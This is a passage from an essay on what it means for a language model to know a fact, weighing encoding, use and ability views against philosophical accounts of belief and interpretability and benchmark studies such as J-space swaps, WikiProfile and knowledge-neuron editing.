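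Herrmann and Levinstein show by experiment that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Uniformity and use are not enough either, even together. For example, a model might represent whether a noun is singular or plural in the same way across all topics, and use this to choose verb forms. This representation would be uniform and used, but it wouldn't mark anything as true or false.

### From belief to knowledge

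The claim that unused information is not knowledge goes further than any of these accounts. Harding discusses parts of a system and sets aside what the system as a whole thinks, Herrmann and Levinstein discuss only belief, and Yetman leaves open whether representations amount to knowledge. To reach the claim, one must add that knowing something requires believing it, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it or would use it when it matters. So information that the system neither uses nor would use when it matters isn't knowledge.

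Four of the five definitions that Fierro and colleagues collected support the first premise. For the second, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief appeals to some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.

The conclusion implies that a model must use information to know it, but that using it is not enough. A model might rely on the idea that Salvador was Brazil's capital immediately before Brasília whenever the question arose. It would then believe this, but it couldn't know it, because it is false. Most philosophers would add that a true belief must also be justified in some way, or be formed reliably, to count as knowledge.

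A defender of the encoding view can reject either premise. Against the first, they could point out that K, the measure Gekhman and colleagues use, is defined without reference to belief, and argue that the philosophical definitions were made for people. The second premise is stronger than the standards it borrows from. Herrmann and Levinstein chose those standards partly for their usefulness to researchers, and they acknowledge that some accounts of belief require no internal representations at all. Their standards support the claim that it is unhelpful to attribute beliefs to a model based on unused information, which is weaker than the claim that the model has no such beliefs.

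### States that serve one process

Even if use is necessary, some uses seem too narrow to count as belief. The activation that marks "man" as singular could pass Harding's test, but it sounds odd to say that the model believes the subject is singular. Similarly, many English speakers choose the right verb without effort but couldn't state the rule.

The philosopher Stephen Stich called such states "subdoxastic" in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). "Doxastic" means "having to do with belief", and a subdoxastic state helps to produce beliefs without being one. Stich gave two reasons for the distinction. People can usually become aware of their beliefs and report them, but they can't do this with subdoxastic states. Beliefs also combine freely with one another in reasoning, whereas a subdoxastic state contributes to only a limited range of conclusions.

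He illustrated this with grammar. Suppose a woman believes that if English follows a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that the mechanism by which she understands English relies on that rule every time she hears a sentence. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the mechanism doesn't make the rule available to the rest of her reasoning. If she believed that English followed the rule, even on poor evidence, she would probably draw the conclusion.

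This leaves two versions of the use view. On the narrow version, any use that depends on the information is enough, so a model could know a vast number of grammatical details. On the wide version, the information must be available for many purposes, such as reporting and reasoning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a human case that makes the wide version attractive. Visual illusions distort what people see and report, but not necessarily their movements. A woman may misjudge the size of a disc and still open her fingers to the right width as she reaches for it. Her movement relies on accurate information about the disc's size, but few people would say that she knows the size.

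### Information available for many purposes

They were commenting on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested how widely a model can use a piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude models and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues began by finding directions in the activations that correspond to words the model could write. A small change to an activation alters the model's final activations, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They measured these effects, averaged them over a thousand prompts, and converted the result into scores for tokens, which gave them one direction per token at each layer. Moving an activation along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "Spanish" now or later. Because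 the effects are averaged over many prompts, the directions reflect what the model is generally disposed to write, not just what it is about to write in one text.

Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any moment. A few of the directions can together reproduce part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues call that part the "J-space" component, after the Jacobian, a table of such effects. This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

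Their main intervention swaps the amounts of two words' directions in an activation. If the activation contains 4 units of the "Spanish" direction and 1 unit of "French", the swap leaves it with 1 and 4 and changes nothing else. In one experiment, they gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question that followed. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the J-space in all of these tasks, but it affected the answer only when the model had to name the language or reason from it.

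In another experiment, a model continued a text with regular line breaks, which requires keeping some count of characters. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

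While the model is only breaking lines, the count resembles one of Stich's subdoxastic states, because it guides one process and doesn't seem to be available to others. The resemblance ends when someone asks for the count, because the model could output it, while a speaker can't state a rule of grammar just because a linguist asks. Whether information is cut off from other processes may therefore depend on what the model has to do at that moment, so a single task can't settle the question.

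To test availability more directly, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to different questions about the same thing. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. They tried 192 swaps, using countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed as predicted in 76 cases (about 40%), and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were more common where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may hold some concepts in a form that no single word captures.

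The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, using 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model has to identify the animal as a spider. They built a probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, then split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space part fixed. So most of what a probe detects about a concept may have little to do with how the model reasons with it.

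Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, leaving in place those for words the model was already likely to say next. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell close to zero when they did this across a wide range of layers. Performance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed, but performance on trivia questions without options fell well below that of a smaller Claude model. This fits the earlier contrast between recognising an answer and producing it, although the two tests differ in other ways too.

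The study identifies something that proponents of the wide version of the use view can measure. It shows that information can guide one task without being the copy that the model reports or reasons from. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's output, so a swap was likely to change its reports, which makes some of the results less surprising. The effects on reasoning are stronger evidence, but the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. In the experiments on languages and line lengths, the model gave correct answers before the swap, so these experiments leave open whether an answer that only a probe can find, as in the Volvo case, is available for anything else the model does.

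### A fact that never comes up

Suppose Ana learns at school that the chemical symbol for tungsten is W. For the next ten years, nobody asks her about it and the fact influences nothing she does. Surely she still knows it during those years, but she wouldn't if knowledge required actual use.

The usual reply is that use should be understood as a disposition, a notion central to Gilbert Ryle's account of the mind. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Ana would write "W" if a chemistry teacher asked her, and she would notice if a poster gave the symbol as "T". The tree is still different, because it would not act on the number of its rings in any ordinary circumstances. Yetman's conditions include a similar idea. They require the system to be able to exploit the information, and they count what it would do in situations that never arise as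 part of robust behaviour.

This is easier to test in language models than in people. Researchers can ask a model about tungsten even if no user ever has. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model starts each new conversation in the same state. One test therefore doesn't affect the next, and researchers can try many tasks where the fact would make a difference before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

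A disposition can also be present without showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break when it falls. Similarly, exam nerves can keep Ana from writing "Rio" without destroying her disposition to give the right answer, so a defender of the use view can agree that she knows it. Gemma favoured BMW over Volvo as the maker of the B58, but perhaps it too has a disposition to give the right answer, which the strong association between "B58" and BMW blocks. To test this, researchers would have to weaken the association without supplying the answer, and see whether Gemma then named Volvo.

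How much this view counts as knowledge depends on which changes count as removing an obstacle. If any intervention counts, including further training, almost every decodable fact becomes usable, and the view hardly differs from the encoding view. If only the plain question is allowed, Ana doesn't know the answer when her nerves stop her from giving it. A reasonable standard falls between these and allows only changes that let the system use the information it has without adding to it, but it is often hard to tell which changes those are.

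## The view that knowledge is an ability to answer and act

A woman who knows French still knows it when she is asleep. People who say this are predicting that, if she were awake, she would be able to follow a French newspaper or reply to a stranger who asks for directions. On the view that knowledge is an ability, knowing a fact works similarly. Ana knows that Rio was Brazil's capital before Brasília if she can answer correctly and act accordingly across a suitable range of situations, and we can find out whether she can without examining her brain.

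The example of the sleeping French speaker comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that "know" doesn't name an event or a hidden activity. A solicitor drafts wills and defends clients, but he doesn't also perform a secret activity called "solicitoring". Similarly, someone who knows French reads, replies and translates, and there is no separate act of knowing behind what they do.

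Ryle accepted that someone with an ability may sometimes fail to show it. He would still say that someone knows French if she failed to respond while drunk or in a panic, or if she mistranslated a highly technical treatise. She only has to handle most ordinary tasks fairly well. By this standard, one answer of "Salvador" in the Brazilian case is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. But a model that outputs "Salvador" however people phrase the question does lack it, regardless of what a probe finds in its activations.

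A correct performance can also fall short of knowledge. Ryle wrote that a student who can only recite a scientific law hasn't learned it, because he must also be able to apply it to particular cases. A model that completes a memorised sentence with "Rio de Janeiro", but never names Rio in answer to a question, would be in the same position as the student.

People who tie knowledge to use look inside the model for a state that affects its output. Ryle thought such a search was irrelevant, because people often know that John speaks French without discovering any hidden process in him, and finding one would only help them predict what he will do, which they can already do. Few philosophers today would go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that philosophers have long rejected behaviourism, the doctrine they associate with him, and that functionalism has kept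 what was worth keeping. Functionalists accept inner states but define them partly by how they affect behaviour. Someone who holds the ability view can therefore agree that a model's activations explain its abilities, and deny only that activations without the ability amount to knowledge.

### Acting in the light of a fact

Knowing a fact enables people to do many different things. The philosopher John Hyman proposed in 1999 that these things are all guided by the fact. *Knowledge as a Capacity* (Longworth, 2025) explains his proposal as the view that to know something is to be able to act, think or feel in the light of it. The proposal builds on Ryle's example of a skater who keeps to the edge of a pond because he knows that the ice is thin. A skater who only believes that the ice is thin may also keep to the edge, but the explanation is different.

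Longworth uses a case from Jennifer Hornsby to show the difference. A normally reliable friend tells Edmund that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is and just wants to keep him away from there, but happens to be right. Edmund's belief is true and keeps him safe, but the ice being thin is not why he keeps to the edge. He isn't guided by that fact, so he doesn't know it.

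A language model can be right in the same way as Edmund. Suppose a model answers every question about a former capital with the country's most famous city. It correctly says "Rio" for Brazil, but it also says "Sydney" for Australia, where the government sat in Melbourne before it moved to Canberra. Researchers who ask only about Brazil will credit the model with a fact that plays no part in its answer. Testing a range of cases helps to show whether the answers depend on the facts at all, as well as averaging out bad luck.

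Hyman's account also requires more than correct answers. If a model names Rio as Brazil's 1950s capital in a quiz but advises a historian to look for the ministry buildings of that decade in Salvador, the fact guides its quiz answer but not its advice. A wrong quiz answer doesn't settle whether the model knows the fact either, since the fact might still guide its advice.

Longworth raises a difficulty for this account. People sometimes know facts that they can't bring to mind, and those facts can't guide them until they do. The reason they can't act on such a fact seems to be that they can't recall it, which suggests that recall is the more basic ability. John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher, held that knowing a fact is being able to become consciously aware of it, and that this awareness makes the fact available for action. Longworth doesn't settle the dispute. Cook Wilson's view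 is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear whether they are conscious of anything, but the order he describes is still useful, since a model may store a fact without being able to recall it, or recall it without acting on it.

### An examinee who thinks he is guessing

The argument that unused information isn't knowledge relied on the premise that knowing something requires believing it. Colin Radford challenged that premise in *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966). In his story, a student called Jean is certain he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he gets many of them right, although he feels he is guessing. Surprised, he concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford agreed, arguing that Jean knew Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

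The usual reply is that Jean may not know the date, or may believe it without realising, so the case isn't a clear example of knowledge without belief. Philosophers argued over it in the late 1960s and early 1970s without settling it, partly because they disagreed about what ordinary speakers would say. Later surveys suggest that Radford's judgement is not unusual.

If Radford is right, low confidence does not rule out knowledge. A model that writes "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1603", and is right about most such dates, is much like Jean. His case offers less support for the claim that a model knows an answer it never gives, because Jean does give the right dates, and his record makes luck an unlikely explanation. In some of the *Inside-Out* cases, only the probe picked out the right answer, and the model never gave it. Someone who holds the ability view can drop the belief requirement and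 still deny that the model knew those answers.

### Two rules for one fact

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluations of AI systems usually treat scores as measures of capability without specifying what the capability is. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) specify the capability they test. They count a fact as known if a model can answer questions about it correctly in different wordings and in both directions, for instance from a band to its bassist and from the bassist to the band. Because they judge models only by what they write, the method also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

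The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten tasks. Two of these test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money lists most of its founders and breaks off at "along with bassist", and the model has to supply "Bobby Paterson". The other task uses the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question.

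Four more tasks test knowledge without the passage. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, one in words close to Wikipedia's and the other as a user might put it. Two "reverse" questions name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

The model responds to each task eight times, and another language model marks the responses. The grade for a task q is

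g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses).

Responses that are too vague to mark don't count. A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 for all four questions.

The table shows how a model might do on the invented fact that the engineer Edith Sorley designed the lighthouse at Carrow Point. Calderon and colleagues don't allow reasoning in the encoding tasks, because a model might use it to work out the answer.

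| Task | Correct / incorrect, no reasoning | Grade | Correct / incorrect, with reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | 3 / 4 (one too vague) | 0.43 | – | – |
| Passage, then question | 6 / 2 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Who designed it? | 7 / 1 | 0.88 | 8 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Same, reworded | 5 / 3 | 0.63 | 8 / 0 | 1.00 |
| What did Sorley design? | 4 / 4 | 0.50 | 6 / 2 | 0.75 |
| Same, reworded | 5 / 3 | 0.63 | 7 / 1 | 0.88 |

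The model fails to complete the passage but passes the second encoding task, so it encodes the fact. Without reasoning, it passes three of the four questions and scores exactly 0.5 on the other, which is not enough to pass. It therefore doesn't count as knowing the fact, although 21 of its 32 answers were correct and one more correct answer to the failed question would have changed the result. With reasoning, it passes all four questions.

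### Results for 13 models

The two rules sort facts into five profiles. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than 4 million responses. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models they tested and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Profile | Encoded? | Passes all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
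|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | yes | no, even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all facts, and GPT-5 34%. Reasoning recovered more than half of these facts. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of such facts. These figures describe an earlier generation of models.

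Larger Gemma 3 models mostly encoded more facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because a model can fail to recall a fact in this sense only if it has encoded it.

Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group and 63.3% in the obscure one. This study suggests that, at least for the strongest models, many mistakes about obscure facts are failures of recall, whereas earlier researchers had usually attributed them to failures of storage. Calderon and colleagues add that the apparently hidden knowledge other researchers find with probes may also be information that a model can produce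 if the context resembles the one in which it learned the fact.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules

The encoding test requires one success in two tries, and the knowledge test requires four in four. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each task on either test, and that its results are independent. It would pass at least one encoding task for 96% of facts, but all four questions for only 41%. The study would show a large gap between encoding and recall even though recalling a fact was no harder than completing a passage. Real results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the actual effect must be smaller, but not zero.

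Calderon and colleagues deliberately contrast storing a fact with knowing it. They reason that one success in a suitable context shows that a model has stored a fact, but that knowledge should hold when the question's wording or direction changes. This is a fair reading of what Ryle meant by an ability, though it is stricter than his own standard, which required only that people cope with most ordinary tasks.

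Their figures for GPT-5 suggest that roughly half of the reported gap between encoding and recall depends on requiring success in both directions. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. The direct questions have the same answers as the encoding tasks. If knowing a fact had required passing only the direct questions, about 17% of the encoded facts would have counted as unrecalled instead of 35%.

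The main results held when the researchers used different thresholds, including 0.99, and different ways of treating vague answers. A second language model agreed with the first on 98.2% of the 4,160 responses that both marked. Results did not differ significantly between wording close to Wikipedia's and more natural wording in any of 104 statistical comparisons. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from the marking or from awkward questions, but these checks do not remove the contrast between "some" and "every".

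The encoding tasks may also overestimate how many facts a model encodes, because the passages, which average 116 words, contain clues. A model that is given a band's origin in Glasgow in 1985 and the names of its other members can narrow down who the bassist might be. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But larger models are better at both guessing and storing facts, so their scores may reflect both. Researchers could measure the effect by giving models similar passages about events after their training ended, since any success on those would have to come from the clues.

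### Questions asked backwards

Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often have trouble naming A when asked about B, a failure that Berglund and others named the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model stores a link from A to B but none from B to A.

Calderon and colleagues doubt this explanation. When models had to write the answer, 12 of the 13 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When they chose from four options, nine did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. This pattern persisted when the researchers included facts the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. The researchers infer that the models have the link in both directions but can't always follow it backwards without help.

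The multiple-choice results have another explanation. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model could answer by checking who played bass in each band. That requires only the link from band to bassist, which the reversal curse leaves intact. The results show that the models can use the fact when someone lists the options, but they don't establish that the models store it in both directions.

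### Why reasoning helps

Reasoning helps a lot with these questions, which is surprising because most people wouldn't think that naming a band's bassist takes any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that some happen to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a stored fact, much as people sometimes remember a name by thinking about where they met the person.

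More varied answers would include a correct one now and then, but variety can't make a model correct more consistently. The models trained to reason became more consistent, so variety can't be the main explanation for their results. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. For these models, reasoning seems to have worked more like a few extra guesses.

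Inference is harder to rule out. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the unrecalled facts that the models had encoded, but less than 20% of those they hadn't. The researchers take this as evidence of retrieval, because a model can't retrieve what it never stored. They acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They still favour retrieval because none of the questions needs several steps of deduction.

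These explanations have different implications for what the model knew beforehand. A model that retrieves the bassist's name already had the fact, but one that infers the name from other facts did not.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Ryle noticed that "can" covers very different situations. John Doe can swim because he has learned and not forgotten. Someone else can swim when she tries hard. Richard Roe "can" swim too, if he is willing to learn, but nobody would call him a swimmer yet. In a related case that Longworth discusses, a man indoors doesn't know that it is raining, although he could easily find out by glancing through the window. A language model with access to a search engine is in a similar position for facts it has never stored.

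Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what people mean when they say a model can do something. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), their answer is that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. The condition about trying excuses failures in which the model was doing something else, such as plausibly continuing a Wikipedia article when the researchers wanted a particular name.

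It is hard to tell when a model has "tried" to do a task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to separate a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but fails because nobody invoked it correctly. If researchers count a model as trying only when it succeeds, they can excuse every failure, and no result could show that a model lacks an ability. They need a sign other than success that the model is attempting the task. For example, a model that answers the question about Brazil with the name of a Brazilian city has presumably tried, even if the answer is wrong.

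*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines assistance as a change in a task's input that makes the task easier without changing what the system has stored. Hints and passages are assistance by this definition, and further training isn't. Whether help changes the model is a clear distinction, but it doesn't separate bringing out an ability from teaching it. A multiple-choice list supplies the answer even though it leaves the model unchanged, and training may change the model without teaching it the fact in question.

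Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li devised a test of whether training has taught a model a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (2023), they invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. A sample biography in Part 3.3 (2024) describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and spent her early years in Princeton. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, trained them further on questions and answers about some of the people, and then asked them about the others.

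Allen-Zhu and Li chose nearly every detail at random, so questions about Anya can teach a model how to answer such questions but not where anyone else was born. If the model then gives another person's birthplace correctly, it must have learned it from that person's biography, and the further training only enabled it to use that information.

The results depended on how the biographies were written. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models which had seen one version of each biography answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, although they had memorised the text. Accuracy was above 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Both sets of models received the same kind of further training, but it enabled them to retrieve the facts only if they had seen them in varied forms. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025),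 by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, uses similar biographies and also describes varied text as crucial for acquiring knowledge instead of merely memorising.

If knowledge is encoding, the models in the first group knew the facts, since they could reproduce the sentences containing them. On the ability view, they were like Ryle's student who can only recite the law, and the further training shows that unfamiliarity with questions was not their only problem. The second group better supports the claim that models knew the answers before anyone taught them how to respond.

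Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions into the training from the start. Even with one version of each biography, accuracy rose above 85% on people whose questions the models hadn't seen. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the models learn first from the questions and answers. So the order of training can affect whether a model gains an ability, even when the biographies contain the same facts.

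These models were small and trained on artificial biographies, whereas internet training data contains most well-known facts in hundreds of wordings. Obscure facts may appear in only a few wordings, which would fit the finding that Gemini 3 Pro encoded most of them but often failed to recall them.

For real facts, researchers also need to decide when a model lacked an ability before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes treating a task as beyond a model if the model fails it in all 128 attempts. The model's true success rate is then probably below about 3/128, or 2.3%, since a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of failing every time. The paper calls a task "feasible" only if the success rate exceeds a higher threshold. By this standard, the questions in *Inside-Out* that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts were well beyond it, with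 a success rate probably below 0.3%.

But a low success rate doesn't show why the model fails. Allen-Zhu and Li's models might also have failed 128 times in a row before they had seen any questions, and the group with varied biographies needed only to learn how to answer. Researchers could run a similar test on the unanswered questions in *Inside-Out* by training the model on questions about other companies and products, then asking the original questions again. If the model now answered many of them correctly, and did so more often than a model that had never read about the products in them, someone who holds the ability view could reasonably say that it had known the answers all along.

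## The view that "know" should be withheld or qualified

A driver who says that her satnav thinks she is in the river doesn't mean that the device has thoughts, and her listeners understand this. When researchers say that a language model knows which city was Brazil's capital before Brasília, it is less clear what they mean or how their readers will interpret it.

People who object to the word "know" may be making different claims. Some hold that it is false to say a language model knows something, because a model isn't the kind of thing that can know anything. If they are right, it makes no difference whether the model uses the information. Others think the word is harmless shorthand that researchers can keep using. Still others think it misleads people unless the speaker explains what she measured.

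### Asking a person and asking a model

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is the best-known statement of the objection. Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he answers "Burundi". She then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice might say that Bob and BOT both knew the answer.

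Shanahan thinks Bob and BOT have little in common when they answer "Burundi". Bob understands that a person is asking and wants to tell her something. He could also look at a map, argue about the answer with a friend, and change his mind. The model inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though those words don't state a fact that anyone could know.

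Shanahan thinks "know" is misleading when applied to language models without qualification. Some of his sentences sound like flat denials, such as the remark that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, but he explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he didn't intend a claim about what models fundamentally are. He meant that words such as "belief" aren't always appropriate for what a model writes, even where they would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He is happy to say in conversation that ChatGPT "knows" someone is a computer scientist, but he worries that today's systems are so convincing that people will take the word in its full sense.

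Shanahan thinks how much qualification a system needs depends on what it can do. A simple chatbot asked whether the pot in the kitchen is full can't go and look. He thinks words like "belief" apply most naturally when people find something out and then change what they do. A system that takes in images is somewhat closer to this, one that can also search the web and run programs is closer again, and a robot with a camera is closer still. Many assistants can now take in images, search the web and run programs, so by his standard they need fewer caveats than BOT did.

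Shanahan does not object to saying that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. The comparison could be extended to the Volvo case, in which a probe ranked the right manufacturer first but Gemma favoured BMW. Gemma would be like an encyclopedia with a correct article on Volvo's buses but an index whose entry for "B58" points to the article on BMW. The book contains the right information but doesn't know who makes the bus, and wouldn't know even with a perfect index. Shanahan's argument is about what a system needs before it can have any beliefs at all, so for a bare model it doesn't matter whether a particular fact gets used. It should matter for more capable systems, since he ties belief to behaviour and unused information doesn't affect behaviour.

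Shanahan holds that no mechanism a bare model uses to predict words can itself be sensitive to whether those words are true. This step in his argument looks weaker now, because in *Inside-Out* probes often ranked correct answers above answers that the model was more likely to write. If those probes were responding to correctness, the model's activations contain information beyond which words are likely.

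He has also proposed treating a chatbot's output as role play. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such systems as human, still recommends this. A person playing a confused tourist can say "Salvador" while knowing that it was Rio. But describing a chatbot's output as role play doesn't imply that the system playing the part has human knowledge, so it gives no reason to say that the model knew the right answer.

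### Names that assume the result

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made a related complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers of the time liked to name parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped those parts would have. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he needs to show, and may fool himself as well as his readers. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

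His advice applies equally to probes. Suppose the probe in the Volvo case were called "classifier 34". The result would be that classifier 34, after training on some of the model's right and wrong answers, gave "Volvo Buses" a higher score than "BMW Group". That is still interesting, but the new name no longer suggests that the classifier has found knowledge, so researchers would have to argue that it has.

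Researchers have tested one such name, "knowledge neuron". A neuron here is one of the numbers a model computes partway through a feed-forward network. In 2022, Dai and others argued that a handful of neurons store a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, because switching them off makes the right answer less probable without affecting most other words. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method to look for neurons that store the grammatical agreement between words like "those" and plural nouns, which isn't a fact about the world.

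The method raises a neuron gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the probability of the right word. As the formula is written, the total comes to

score = P(right word, neuron at its actual value) − P(right word, neuron at zero).

If the right word has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 when the neuron is set to zero, the neuron scores 0.15. Researchers keep the neurons that score highly on most prompts and adjust the cut-off until two to five remain. The small number of neurons they find is therefore partly a result of the procedure.

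Niu and colleagues gave BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". They searched its neurons and found one for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the second neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, so BERT had a neuron for plurals by the standards used to identify neurons for facts.

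But the same intervention lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with plurals but can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect both the rule and which words tend to occur together. Editing it also rarely changed which word BERT preferred. In the set of sentences where the edits had the most effect, the share in which BERT preferred the right word fell from 100% to 94.8%.

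Niu and colleagues then tested a method called ROME, which rewrites some of a model's weights to replace one fact with another. After they used it to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL, another older model, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a text began with Ottawa, the model still described that city as Canada's capital, and when a text began with Rome, it described that city as Italy's. After a different edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Across three sets of facts and two models, the edited models gave the new answer at least 96% of the time in the original wording, but much less often when the fact was reversed or a synonym was used. Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward networks hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

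These results are good evidence against the claim that a fact is stored in those few neurons or weights, but weaker evidence that the model as a whole lacks the fact. The model may hold several copies, which would explain why the old answer survived in the reverse direction. Some edits also change the model's answers to related questions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (David Chalmers, 2025) mentions a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. Not every failure with a synonym counts against knowledge. One of the synonyms for "toothache" was "odontalgia", and plenty of people who know that dentists treat toothache couldn't say who treats odontalgia.

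### Truth, belief and justification

Whether "know" misleads people depends on what it implies. A long tradition, dating back to a proposal that Plato discusses and rejects in the *Theaetetus*, holds that someone knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. Ana doesn't know that Rio was Brazil's capital before Brasília if she has never accepted it, or if she believes it only because she picked it at random.

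In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge. In a well-known example of this kind, John sees a dog in a field, takes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of his sight. John has a good reason for his true belief, but he is right by luck. Philosophers have since proposed ways to repair or replace the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

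Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions from this literature into conditions for language models, with p standing for any statement.

| Definition | The model knows p if |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p and everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it |
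| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at the truth |
| Prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about relevant things that follow from it |

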